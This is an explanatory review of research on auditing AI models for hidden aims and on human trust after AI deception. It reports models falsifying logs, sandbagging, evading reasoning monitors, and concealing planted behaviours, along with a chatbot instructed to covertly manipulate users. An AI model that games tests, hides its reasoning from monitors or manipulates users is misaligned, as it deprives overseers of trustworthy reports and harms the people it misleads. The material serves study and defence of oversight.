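Incriminating passages in a model's written reasoning are strong evidence of a problem. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the model may leave something out or readers may miss it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, which they noticed only by reading many examples by hand. Developers also cannot safely penalise a model for writing suspicious passages, because it may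 learn to omit them and behave as before.

One of Apollo's scenarios pushes a model to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, falsification and related misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. Written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing that reasoning down.

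OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results don't show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

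This affects one of the most encouraging results in the system card. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. A sample that large can reveal much rarer faults than a few hundred staged tests. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning now reveals less, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that reviewers no longer see. The tests of planted targets and blocked actions are less affected, because they record what the model did. Astra also improved on those, so the fall in flags probably reflects at least some real improvement.

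### Examining internal activity

A model turns its input into an answer through a series of calculations. Researchers can record the intermediate numbers, known as activations, and look for patterns that accompany deception. They usually use a probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on activations from examples such as honest and dishonest answers. A probe could detect deception even when a model's actions and written reasoning both look innocent.

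Apollo argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that outside testers need white-box access because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests of behaviour alone. Ashok, Armstrong and May give another reason in *Seamless Deception* (2026). They trained classifiers to detect when a model was pretending not to know something. The classifiers beat human judges on small models but did no better than chance on any model with more than 70 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that seeing only a model's inputs and outputs seriously limits testers.

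*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a police questioning technique that checks whether a suspect recognises details only the culprit should know. The method compares a model's activations across possible answers to tell whether the model is hiding the right answer or does not know it. This could help testers find sandbagging, in which a model underperforms to conceal an ability. The method works on models that nobody has trained to evade it, so a result that shows no concealment is much less reassuring if the developer, or an attacker who altered the model, had a reason to defeat the test.

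### Audits of models with planted secrets

To test whether auditors can detect a hidden aim, researchers need a model whose aim they already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know the model's aim to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The models often admitted their behaviour when first asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation counted as a success if any of the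 agent's ten final guesses was right.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set auditors a harder problem. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, or blue team, could at first question the models and examine their activations, and in a second phase could also train them.

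| Audit | Honest models included? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | No | Three of four teams found the hidden aim |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | No | Agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | No | 58.0% |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | Yes, three of five | One model of five classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | Yes, three of five | Two of five |

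Auditors did worst when some of the models were honest. In the other two audits, they knew there was something to find, so accusing a model of hiding something was always correct. In Taylor and colleagues' first phase, the blue team wrongly accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. It judged only one of the five correctly, and would have got three right by calling them all honest. One team and five models are too few to estimate a general success rate, and the red team was trying to mislead the auditors. Still, a user deciding whether to trust a particular model faces the same kind of question as the blue team, since most models may be hiding nothing of this kind.

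In AuditBench, access to a model's internals was of limited help, and the best tool did not use it. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue outside its usual chat format, and the continuations often revealed the hidden behaviour. Tools that used activations improved average results from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly worsened them on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The investigating agent sometimes failed to follow up a useful clue from a tool. In one case, the clue concerned programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was cheating on the tests. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and more capable agents may make better use of such clues.

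Planted secrets may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a secret can leave a recognisable trace, whereas an aim that developed gradually over a model's whole training might be more spread out. But Taylor and colleagues suggest that accidental sandbagging could be easier to detect than the sandbagging in their study, because the model might reason about it in writing.

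Developers can sometimes remove sandbagging without detecting it, which may be the most useful result for them. When Taylor and colleagues trained the two sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, both returned to full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it could not reliably identify the sandbagging ones. But a developer could train every model this way before measuring the most it can do. The method requires a known correct answer, and the researchers caution that password-triggered sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model reasons its way into.

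### Training a model to report on itself

It is easy to ask a model about its aims, but a model that is hiding them can lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make the answers more reliable by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit simple mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The model learned to respond honestly when asked afterwards whether its answer had been true.

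They then gave the model four long tasks, each with a secret aim it was told to keep confidential. In one, it acted as a travel assistant that had to book only American Airlines flights, even when they cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret aim, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no secret aim, it falsely confessed to one in at most 1% of cases. The detection score, which combines missed aims and false confessions, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

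If those rates held in everyday use, a denial would be very strong evidence that a model had no secret aim. They imply that the trained model denied having one at least 25 times as often when it had none as when it had one. By comparison, a hundred clean checks in the earlier company example multiplied the odds of soundness by only about 2.5. But the aims in this experiment were written in the model's instructions, where it could easily read them. The experiment does not show that a model would report an aim it acquired during training, which it might not be able to describe.

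The model also reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. It admitted to causing harm less readily when asked, partly because some of the aims were undesirable without being obviously harmful. After self-report training, it pursued the secret aims about as successfully as before and escaped a separate AI monitor about as often. The training could therefore help a developer find misconduct, but only if someone questions the model and acts on its answers.

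Training can also make models much less likely to confess, as it did when Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models in AuditBench to keep their secrets. If a chatbot denies having a hidden aim, the user cannot tell from the denial which kind of training it has had.

### What users must take on trust

Anyone relying on these results has to trust that the tested model is the one they are using. Apollo often tests a version from before release. In May 2025, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Further training could make the released model less deceptive than the version tested, but it could also make a model with a clean report more deceptive.

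Users also depend on the tester to interpret the results fairly. OpenAI built and sells Astra, and most of the figures in Astra's system card come from OpenAI's own tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to say more clearly that finding no failures in testing does not establish reliability in other settings. The original figures may have been accurate, but people who read only the first version had less warning about what they could conclude from them.

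Testing by a competitor removes some of this conflict of interest, because a competitor has less reason to excuse another company's model. In 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own and found none from either company "egregiously misaligned", though all of them behaved in concerning ways in some simulations. Anthropic was reassured partly because the models had already been in public use for a while. A competitor may also use methods similar to the developer's and miss the same problems.

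Independent testers have less to gain from a favourable result but still need developers to give them access and time. Users without technical training can check whether a report includes the version tested, the access the testers had, and how often their method wrongly flags honest models. They can also check whether the tester has published unwelcome results. Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 gave users almost no information about how far to trust that model, but it is some evidence that Apollo does not approve every model it examines.

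## Experiments on what people do when they learn an AI misled them

A technical test that shows an AI is hiding something can change users' trust only once they hear about it. In a few experiments, researchers controlled how and when people found out. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 American adults seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw warnings about its tactics during the conversation, and everyone learned its aim at the end.

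### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and how sure they were of each rating. The statements covered subjects such as overwork and whether to trust companies with personal data. Each person then picked one of the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages about it.

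The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful aim without revealing that it had one. For example, it might nudge someone asking about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, and it backed off when people resisted. An earlier version was so pushy that people noticed the manipulation on their own, so the researchers made it subtler.

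Both groups used the same chatbot, but 250 people saw an ordinary chat window and 238 saw an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled each manipulative reply with the type of pressure used (emotional, cognitive or social). Users could open the reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how the tactic worked and what aim it might serve.

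People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Individuals in both groups varied widely, and the benefit of the warnings did not detectably depend on the topic. The researchers tested the notice, labels and explanations together, so they cannot say which of them reduced the shift.

Persuasion may not explain all of the remaining 3.3 points. People discussed statements they had rated unusually low, and such ratings tend to rise when people rate the same statements again, because some were low by chance. This would affect both groups equally, so it would not change the 12-point difference between them, but it could make 78% an underestimate. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, persuasion accounts for 13.3 points in one group and 1.3 in the other, a reduction of 90%.

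Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. The people the chatbot had misled became as sure of their new opinions as the warned group became of opinions that had barely changed, so people's confidence did not show whether they had avoided being manipulated.

The warnings did not tell people how to respond. Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the warned group by how people responded. People disputed the substance of the advice in 28.4% of messages and tried to change how the chatbot responded in 24.0%, for instance by asking for other options. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%. One wrote, "I need objective advice, not flattery". Another 40.5% of messages showed no resistance, but that figure includes messages people sent before the first warning appeared.

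People who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). Arguing may have protected those who resisted more, or people who already disagreed may have both argued more and moved less. The experiment required at least seven messages, so it could not show how many people would have ended the chat early.

### Motives and competence

Participants rated the chatbot and its advice from 1 to 7 after the conversation, but before learning the chatbot's aim. The last column of the table gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

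| Rating | Without warnings | With warnings | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | −0.78 |
| It is sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 | −0.76 |
| It is capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | −0.52 |
| Its advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 | 0.67 |
| I plan to act on at least some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | −0.52 |

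The warnings lowered people's view of the chatbot's ethics and intentions much more than their view of its capability. This roughly fits the distinction between ability, benevolence and integrity, since a manipulator can still be skilled. Capability ratings were nevertheless a full point lower in the warned group, although Smith and colleagues conclude that people did not necessarily see the chatbot as less competent. People therefore did not keep the two judgements entirely separate, which is reasonable because an adviser that slants its answers gives worse advice, even if it is fluent.

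Willingness to follow the advice also differed less than belief in the chatbot's good intentions. The question asked whether people would act on at least some of the advice, which is not necessarily careless even if they distrusted the chatbot, because a manipulative adviser can mix in sound suggestions. The difference in how far people's beliefs moved was smaller too (*d* = 0.50), about the same size as the difference in willingness to follow the advice.

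Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, used a robot arm to copy the street vendors who offer a customer a cone and keep pulling it away. Ninety people each took a cone-shaped object from the robot twice, once directly and once after a series of these tricks. After the tricks, they rated the robot as more competent but less ethical, transparent and benevolent.

The rise in competence ratings was the least secure of these results. It appeared when the researchers pooled all the participants, but was not statistically significant in any of the three groups, which each saw a trick of a different length. Reliability ratings fell more than any of the moral ratings. Reliability is a judgement about performance, and the robot kept failing to hand over the cone, so people had good reason to mark it down.

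This experiment has little bearing on concealment because the robot played its tricks in full view, and they were harmless and over within a minute or so. People also enjoyed the deceptive handover more than the plain one. The experiment does show that someone can think more of a machine's skill and less of its character at the same time, so a single trust score could fail to show either change.

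### Finding out afterwards

After participants in the chatbot experiment gave their ratings, Smith and colleagues told both groups that the chatbot had been following instructions to manipulate them, and explained the goal of the manipulation. The participants then rated the advice again.

The unwarned group's willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63, and its rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93. The warned group's willingness fell from 3.23 to 2.81, and its accuracy rating fell from 3.76 to 3.15. The unwarned group's ratings of accuracy, balance and bias changed more, as expected of people hearing the news for the first time. In written answers, warned participants more often said the news confirmed a suspicion.

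At the end, the researchers told participants exactly what the chatbot had been doing. Even then, those who had seen no warning labels along the way rated its advice more favorably on all five questions than the labeled group had before the disclosure.

One possible reason is that the labels pointed to particular phrases, whereas the reveal left people to work out which advice was tainted. People may also have wanted their second ratings to look consistent with those they had given minutes earlier. The advice may have differed too, since the chatbot backed off when people resisted, and warned people had more reason to resist. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

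Participants gave their final belief ratings before they learned the chatbot's aim, so the experiment also doesn't show how much of the 15.3-point shift remained afterward. In everyday use, this could matter more than the ratings of the chatbot. Someone who learns months later that an assistant was steering them can easily stop using it, but may no longer remember which of their opinions came from it.

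### Whether distrust spreads to other AI

Smith and colleagues also measured spillover, which occurs when people who lose trust in one system also lose trust in others. Participants answered four questions about AI assistants in general, on the same seven-point scale, before the conversation and again after the reveal.

| View of AI assistants in general | Without warnings, before and after | With warnings, before and after |
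|---|---|---|
| They give useful and competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Seven of the eight averages fell significantly. The exception was the unwarned group's belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind, which hardly changed. Perceived honesty fell the most, by about half a point. The warnings made a much larger difference, of 1.5 points or more, to people's views of the chatbot's own ethics and intentions, so people seem to have blamed mainly the system they had used.

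Smith and colleagues attribute the general fall to exposure to a manipulative chatbot. Their design cannot establish this, because no group talked to an honest chatbot, and everyone who talked to the manipulative one heard about its aim afterwards. The fall could come from the chatbot's behaviour, from learning its aim, or from the questionnaire, which had just asked people whether the aim was morally wrong. About a quarter of the warned group had also discussed AI itself, such as its use for mental health support, and the chatbot's arguments may have changed their opinions directly.

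The difference between the two groups is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to see warnings or not. Belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people who saw the warnings (*d* = −0.32). Everyone eventually learned the chatbot's aim, so something about seeing the manipulation labelled as it happened made people think worse of AI assistants in general. On the other three questions, the declines did not differ detectably between the groups.

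Some spillover is reasonable, because participants had learned that a short set of instructions could turn a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, against its user without the user noticing. That risk applies to AI assistants generally, but it isn't evidence that the assistant they use at home has such instructions, so a large fall in trust would have been an overreaction. The spillover is in line with the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, where part of people's confidence in an AI system carried over from one task to an unrelated one. Smith and colleagues measured the effect within minutes of the reveal, and it may not last.

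### Where the warnings came from

DISARM could label the chatbot's tactics because the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply, naming its tactic and aim, and the interface displayed what the plan contained. The company behind a real manipulative assistant would have no reason to share such plans, and a model that had acquired a covert aim in training might not write one.

The researchers tried to detect the tactics from the conversation alone and gave up. Two of them labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task agreed with them barely more than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% reduction therefore shows what people can do with inside information, and a detector that had to guess would probably achieve less. The researchers' modest agreement is also a problem because developers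 usually train and test detectors against human labels. If careful readers disagree about which replies are manipulative, it is unclear what a detector should learn.

Real detectors also raise false alarms. This experiment could not measure the harm those cause, because everyone in the warned group was talking to a manipulative chatbot and suspicion was always the right response. The warnings may have helped people tell manipulative advice from sound advice, or they may have made people wary of everything the chatbot wrote. In the second case, a few mistaken warnings about an honest chatbot would lead people to reject good advice. A third group that saw warnings about an honest chatbot would have shown which effect the warnings had.

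People also had to trust the labels. In a trial run with 12 volunteers, none rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. One described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." This readiness to accept labels is useful when the labels are right, but a company could just as easily put reassuring labels on its own product.

### Who gets the blame

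Smith and colleagues studied one kind of concealment, a hidden aim. Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked whether people judge some kinds of robot deception more harshly than others. They wrote one story for each of the three types in Danaher's classification and had 498 people read one story each. In the story about external state deception, a care robot tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive. In the hidden state story, a housekeeping robot secretly films the guests in a holiday rental. In the superficial state story, a robot in a home goods shop says it is in pain while helping to move a heavy object, and a worker has a colleague take its place.

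| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Readers who called it unjustifiable | Readers who thought only the robot deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 10 | 79% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 58 | 20% |
| False pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 38 | 75% |

Readers condemned the secret filming most, which fits Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the most worrying kind. They were less tolerant than he is of superficial state deception, such as the robot's false pain. They found the false pain about as deceptive as the outright lie, but they disapproved of it and mostly approved of the lie. When asked how the robot's behaviour could be justified, many readers of the first story said the lie spared the woman distress. Far fewer found any justification for the filming, and those who did usually mentioned safety or burglary.

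These results do not show that people object to hidden states as such. Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differed in who benefited. The lie was meant to comfort the person who heard it, while the filming served somebody else at the guests' expense. People would probably also condemn secret filming of holiday guests by a human cleaner or a camera hidden in a smoke alarm. A fairer comparison would include a robot that hides a capacity in order to help its user and one that lies for profit.

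The researchers also asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of the about 160 people who read the filming story, 111 named the property's owner or manager, who had put the robot in the house, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. The article's summary nevertheless attributes hidden state deception to the robot's "designers". More people blamed a programmer for the lie about the husband (36) than for the filming.

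Readers seem to have looked for whoever stood to gain, which was easy to identify in the filming story. It would be harder with a coding agent that reports unfinished work as finished, since neither the user nor the developer wants that. Users might blame the developer for careless training, or the agent itself. Rosero and colleagues did not include such a story. They suggest that people who discover hidden deception could lose trust in robot makers and in robotics generally, but they measured blame and approval, not trust. Their readers also had nothing at stake and learned about the deception from a short text, which most of them read and answered questions about in under five minutes.

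### Owning up and being found out

In both studies, someone else exposed the deception, and the robots and the chatbot never admitted it. Evidence comparing admission with exposure has to come from experiments about people who use AI, in which people conceal their use of AI rather than anything the AI did.

People react to AI involvement even when nobody has hidden it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five short games for money. In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. In the trust game, a player chooses whether to send money to a partner, who can then return some of it. Participants trusted a human partner 74% of the time, but only 62% when ChatGPT was deciding for that partner. They also cooperated less often in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain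 by betraying the other (49% against 56%), and offered less when proposing how to split a sum.

This caution was mostly a mistake. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that ChatGPT tended to make cooperative and generous choices, so people lost much of the money by guarding against a betrayal that was unlikely to happen. The exception was a game where both players had to pick the same item from a list, because ChatGPT rarely chose the popular answer.

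When participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to be using ChatGPT. That expectation was correct, since players handed over about 41% of their decisions when their partners would not know. Trust did not fall, although likely AI involvement should lower it somewhat if known involvement does. The design may partly explain this. Where AI use was open, each person gave one answer for a human decision and another for ChatGPT's, and putting the two cases side by side may have prompted people to treat them differently.

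ChatGPT misled nobody in Dvorak and colleagues' games, and players knew it was involved before they decided, so the study provides a baseline more than a test of betrayal. An experiment that revealed a supposed human adviser to be a lying AI would measure dislike of AI and the reaction to the lie together. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem because all their participants knew from the start that they were talking to a chatbot.

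People can place a great deal of trust in an AI while they believe it is human. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, had 22 people exchange messages for a week with what they believed were two other people. One was a language model. Participants trusted it more than the real person, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human. The sample is very small, and the results describe trust before participants learned of the deception, not after. But they show how much trust and compliance a deceiver may lose by disclosing the AI.

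In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) compared disclosing AI use with having it exposed. Across thirteen experiments, they asked how much people trusted professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds that had used AI in their work. Those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who said nothing. Softer wording did not prevent the loss, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But *The Transparency Dilemma* reports a larger loss when a third party exposed the AI use.

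People who keep quiet about using AI therefore lose the least trust if nobody finds out and the most if they are exposed. To illustrate, if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure would, keeping quiet preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. If exposure reduces trust four times as much, the threshold drops to a quarter. This is consistent with a suggestion in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* that the threat of exposure can persuade people to follow a disclosure rule, provided that an organisation enforces it strictly with tools such as AI detectors.

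A developer that finds covert behaviour in its own model faces a similar choice, and may have more reason to stay silent, because outsiders are not yet good at finding hidden aims. The comparison is limited because using AI to mark essays or draw up a budget is not a betrayal. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that such use is not quite legitimate. A developer that reports deception by its product admits something worse, so it may lose more trust than the professors did. But unlike a professor who mentions an AI proofreader, it may also gain some credit for volunteering information that hurts its interests.

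Li, Phuong and Tan trained a version of GPT-4.1 to admit its secret aims when asked, which is the closest case to an AI itself owning up. Results on human disclosure suggest that users might trust a model more if it confesses its aim than if an outsider uncovers it. But users might instead take the confession only as proof that the model had been deceiving them. An experimenter could test this with the chatbot that Smith and colleagues built. The chatbot would admit its aim to one group of users, and the interface would reveal it to another.

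## Experiments on repairing trust

An AI system that has misled its users may still be useful to them, so they and its developer can both have reasons to want trust restored. Most experiments on restoring trust involve robots that make mistakes. An experiment on trust between people provides a good baseline for repairing trust after lies. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played a game for money with a partner who cheated them at first and then reformed.

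### Cheated, or cheated and lied to

In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much of it to return. The partner was fictional, and the researchers had scripted its decisions so that it returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned. All participants knew that they would be paid for only one round, drawn at random.

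Before each of the first two rounds, half the participants also received a handwritten note in which the partner said they would return $12, so the partner lied to these people as well as cheating them. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise, both or neither. The apology expressed regret for taking so much but did not mention the lies. The promise included the words "I will always return $9 every round, including the last one."

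The table shows how often people passed their money in rounds 3 to 6, when the partner was behaving fairly. The percentages are calculated from the average earnings Schweitzer and colleagues report.

| Message before round 3 | Partner had only cheated | Partner had also lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% |

Participants knew that the promise cost the partner nothing to send. Among people who had not received the lies, it still raised the share who passed their money in round 3, before they had seen any fair behaviour, by 58 percentage points. After the lies, it raised that share by only about 7 points.

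The promise helped trust recover sooner, but it mattered less as the fair returns accumulated. By round 6, among people the partner had only cheated, those who received a promise passed their money 7 percentage points more often than those who received no message, a difference that could be due to chance. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a promise signals an intention to change, which the partner's actions also show after several rounds.

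The apology had no detectable effect in either case. It contained no explanation and no offer to pay the money back, and the researchers accept that a fuller apology, or one that mentioned the lies, might have worked better.

The damage from the lies emerged gradually. Among people who received no message before round 3, those whose partner had lied were as likely to pass their money in that round as those whose partner had only cheated. By round 6 they were 36 percentage points less likely to, because the fair returns had won back far fewer of them. The researchers conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but they are extrapolating from a curve fitted to a few rounds. The curve predicts that people without a message would eventually pass their money 89% of the time if the partner had only cheated and 52% if the partner had also lied. With both a promise and an apology,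 the prediction after lies rises to 73%.

People who received the lies passed their money 66% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45% for the others, so more of them lost money. Their lasting distrust may partly reflect resentment over those losses. There is some evidence against this, because people who trusted early, and so lost more, also tended to trust more later.

After the game, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability. Where the partner had only cheated, the average was 4.77 out of 7 with a promise and 3.48 without a message, even though the partner had behaved identically. That difference is reasonable, because the partner had kept the promise five times by then, which gave participants some evidence of honesty that the other group did not have. Where the partner had lied, the promise made much less difference (2.65 against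 2.21).

### How each kind of repair should work

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) links each of the four common verbal repairs to a different process. An apology expresses regret and invites forgiveness. A promise turns attention from past to future behaviour, so that the person in effect forgets the violation. An explanation informs the person why the violation happened. A denial rejects the blame or shifts it elsewhere, which Esterwood describes as misinforming. That description assumes the denial is false, since a truthful denial also informs. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction; Esterwood and Robert, 2022) notes that researchers still dispute how these repairs work.

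As in the company example, an explanation or a promise does more to repair trust when someone can check it. A plain apology often contains nothing to check, which could be one reason the apology in the money game had so little effect. The players had a record of the partner's behaviour, but they could not learn from the apology how the partner would act in the next round.

### A robot that keeps making mistakes

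Esterwood built a virtual warehouse in which a person and a robot load ten boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot picks up a box, and the person compares its serial number with the one on a screen. The team gains a point for each correct box and loses one for each incorrect box. Picking the wrong box also wastes time, and the person can see both the time and the score.

*Robots who goof: can we trust them again?*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment with 164 people in which a robot followed its mistakes with a single short sentence. The robot apologized ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box"), explained ("I see that was the wrong serial number"), or denied the mistake, insisting that it had picked the correct box and that something else must have gone wrong. Sentences this short can hardly test everything an apology might do, but they resemble what many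 chatbots write when a user corrects them.

In a separate experiment, the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* tested the four repairs on 240 people working with a robot that made three mistakes. No repair fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in their eyes, which Esterwood says was true of both ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst.

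Restoring trust completely would have been a mistake, so falling short of that does not mean the repairs failed. The robot picked three wrong boxes in a job of ten, and nothing it said made it better at reading serial numbers. If it promised to do better after its first mistake, it broke that promise with its second. Anyone who trusted it as much at the end as at the start would have been ignoring good evidence.

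It is also hard to tell from the study when trust fell or recovered, because participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, at the end. *When Robots Say No* (2025) also objects that the robot's continued mistakes may have left no time for trust to recover between them. In a related experiment that measured trust after each mistake, repairs made a significant difference only after the second mistake. Lionel Robert, who worked with Esterwood on the 240-person study, suggests in the University of Michigan release that the study's "three strikes" result may also apply between people. The money game gives some reason to doubt this, since many players came to trust a partner who had cheated them twice. However, that partner then stopped cheating, whereas the robot kept making mistakes.

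Denial probably failed in the warehouse because people could see from the serial number on the box that it was false. Denial worked better for breaches of integrity in the earlier studies by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, where participants watched a job candidate answer an accusation about a tax return and had no comparable way to check the answer. A user who cannot inspect what an AI agent did is closer to those participants than to the warehouse workers, so we shouldn't expect denials by AI systems or their makers to fail as reliably as the robot's did.

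Other experiments also found problems with denial. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, whether the robot had failed through lack of competence or lack of integrity. Apologies worked better on people who were already inclined to trust, so an apology's success may depend partly on who hears it.

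*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites studies in which apologies worked better when the robot blamed itself, and denial sometimes did worse than saying nothing. In other research it cites, trust fell further after a broken promise than after simpler repairs had failed. This fits the idea that people can check a promise, so keeping or breaking it gives them evidence that a plain apology would not. In the warehouse, however, promises ended up no worse than apologies or explanations. People may not have taken a robot's one-line promise seriously enough to resent it being broken.

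People may also feel better about a robot without becoming much more confident that it works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot failed at a delivery task and an information-gathering task and then apologised with facial expressions and sounds. People felt better about the interaction afterwards, but the apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable and capable. The share willing to give it another try fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. The drop seems sensible, since the robot had failed again after apologising.

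### Pointing out a mistake early

A chatbot's user may not notice a mistake until much later, unlike the person in the warehouse, who was in charge of checking and could see the robot's mistakes. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) had participants build LEGO cars with instructions from a language-model assistant that made mistakes. Participants trusted the assistant significantly more when it actively communicated its mistakes than when it did not try to repair trust. Communicating mistakes early tended to work better than doing so late.

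Klein and colleagues conclude that communicating failures is important for appropriate calibration. However, their result shows that trust was higher, and whether it was also better calibrated depends on whether the rest of the instructions were reliable.

Self-correction can justify greater trust in a system even if it makes just as many mistakes. Suppose 10% of the instructions an assistant gives a builder are wrong, but the assistant points out eight of every ten mistakes, with no false alarms. Of every 100 instructions, 92 stand, and only two of those are wrong. The builder can then rely on an instruction that the assistant has not withdrawn, knowing that it has about a 2% chance of being wrong instead of 10%. An assistant that apologises just as often, but only after the builder has found the fault, offers no such benefit.

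This depends on which mistakes the assistant catches. If it points out only those the builder would have noticed anyway, such as a wheel that won't fit, its silence doesn't show that it has avoided less obvious ones. A user might conclude from a series of candid corrections that the assistant is careful about everything. If an assistant conceals some of its actions, regularly admitting small errors could even make users less likely to suspect it.

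An attempt to repair trust can work better if it comes later than straight after the mistake. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) studied a robot that guided people in a simulated office evacuation. It could apologise, promise to do better or give people further reasons to trust it. *When Robots Say No* reports that, in research on such evacuations, more people followed the robot out of the building when it attempted the repair during the emergency than when it did so straight after its mistake.

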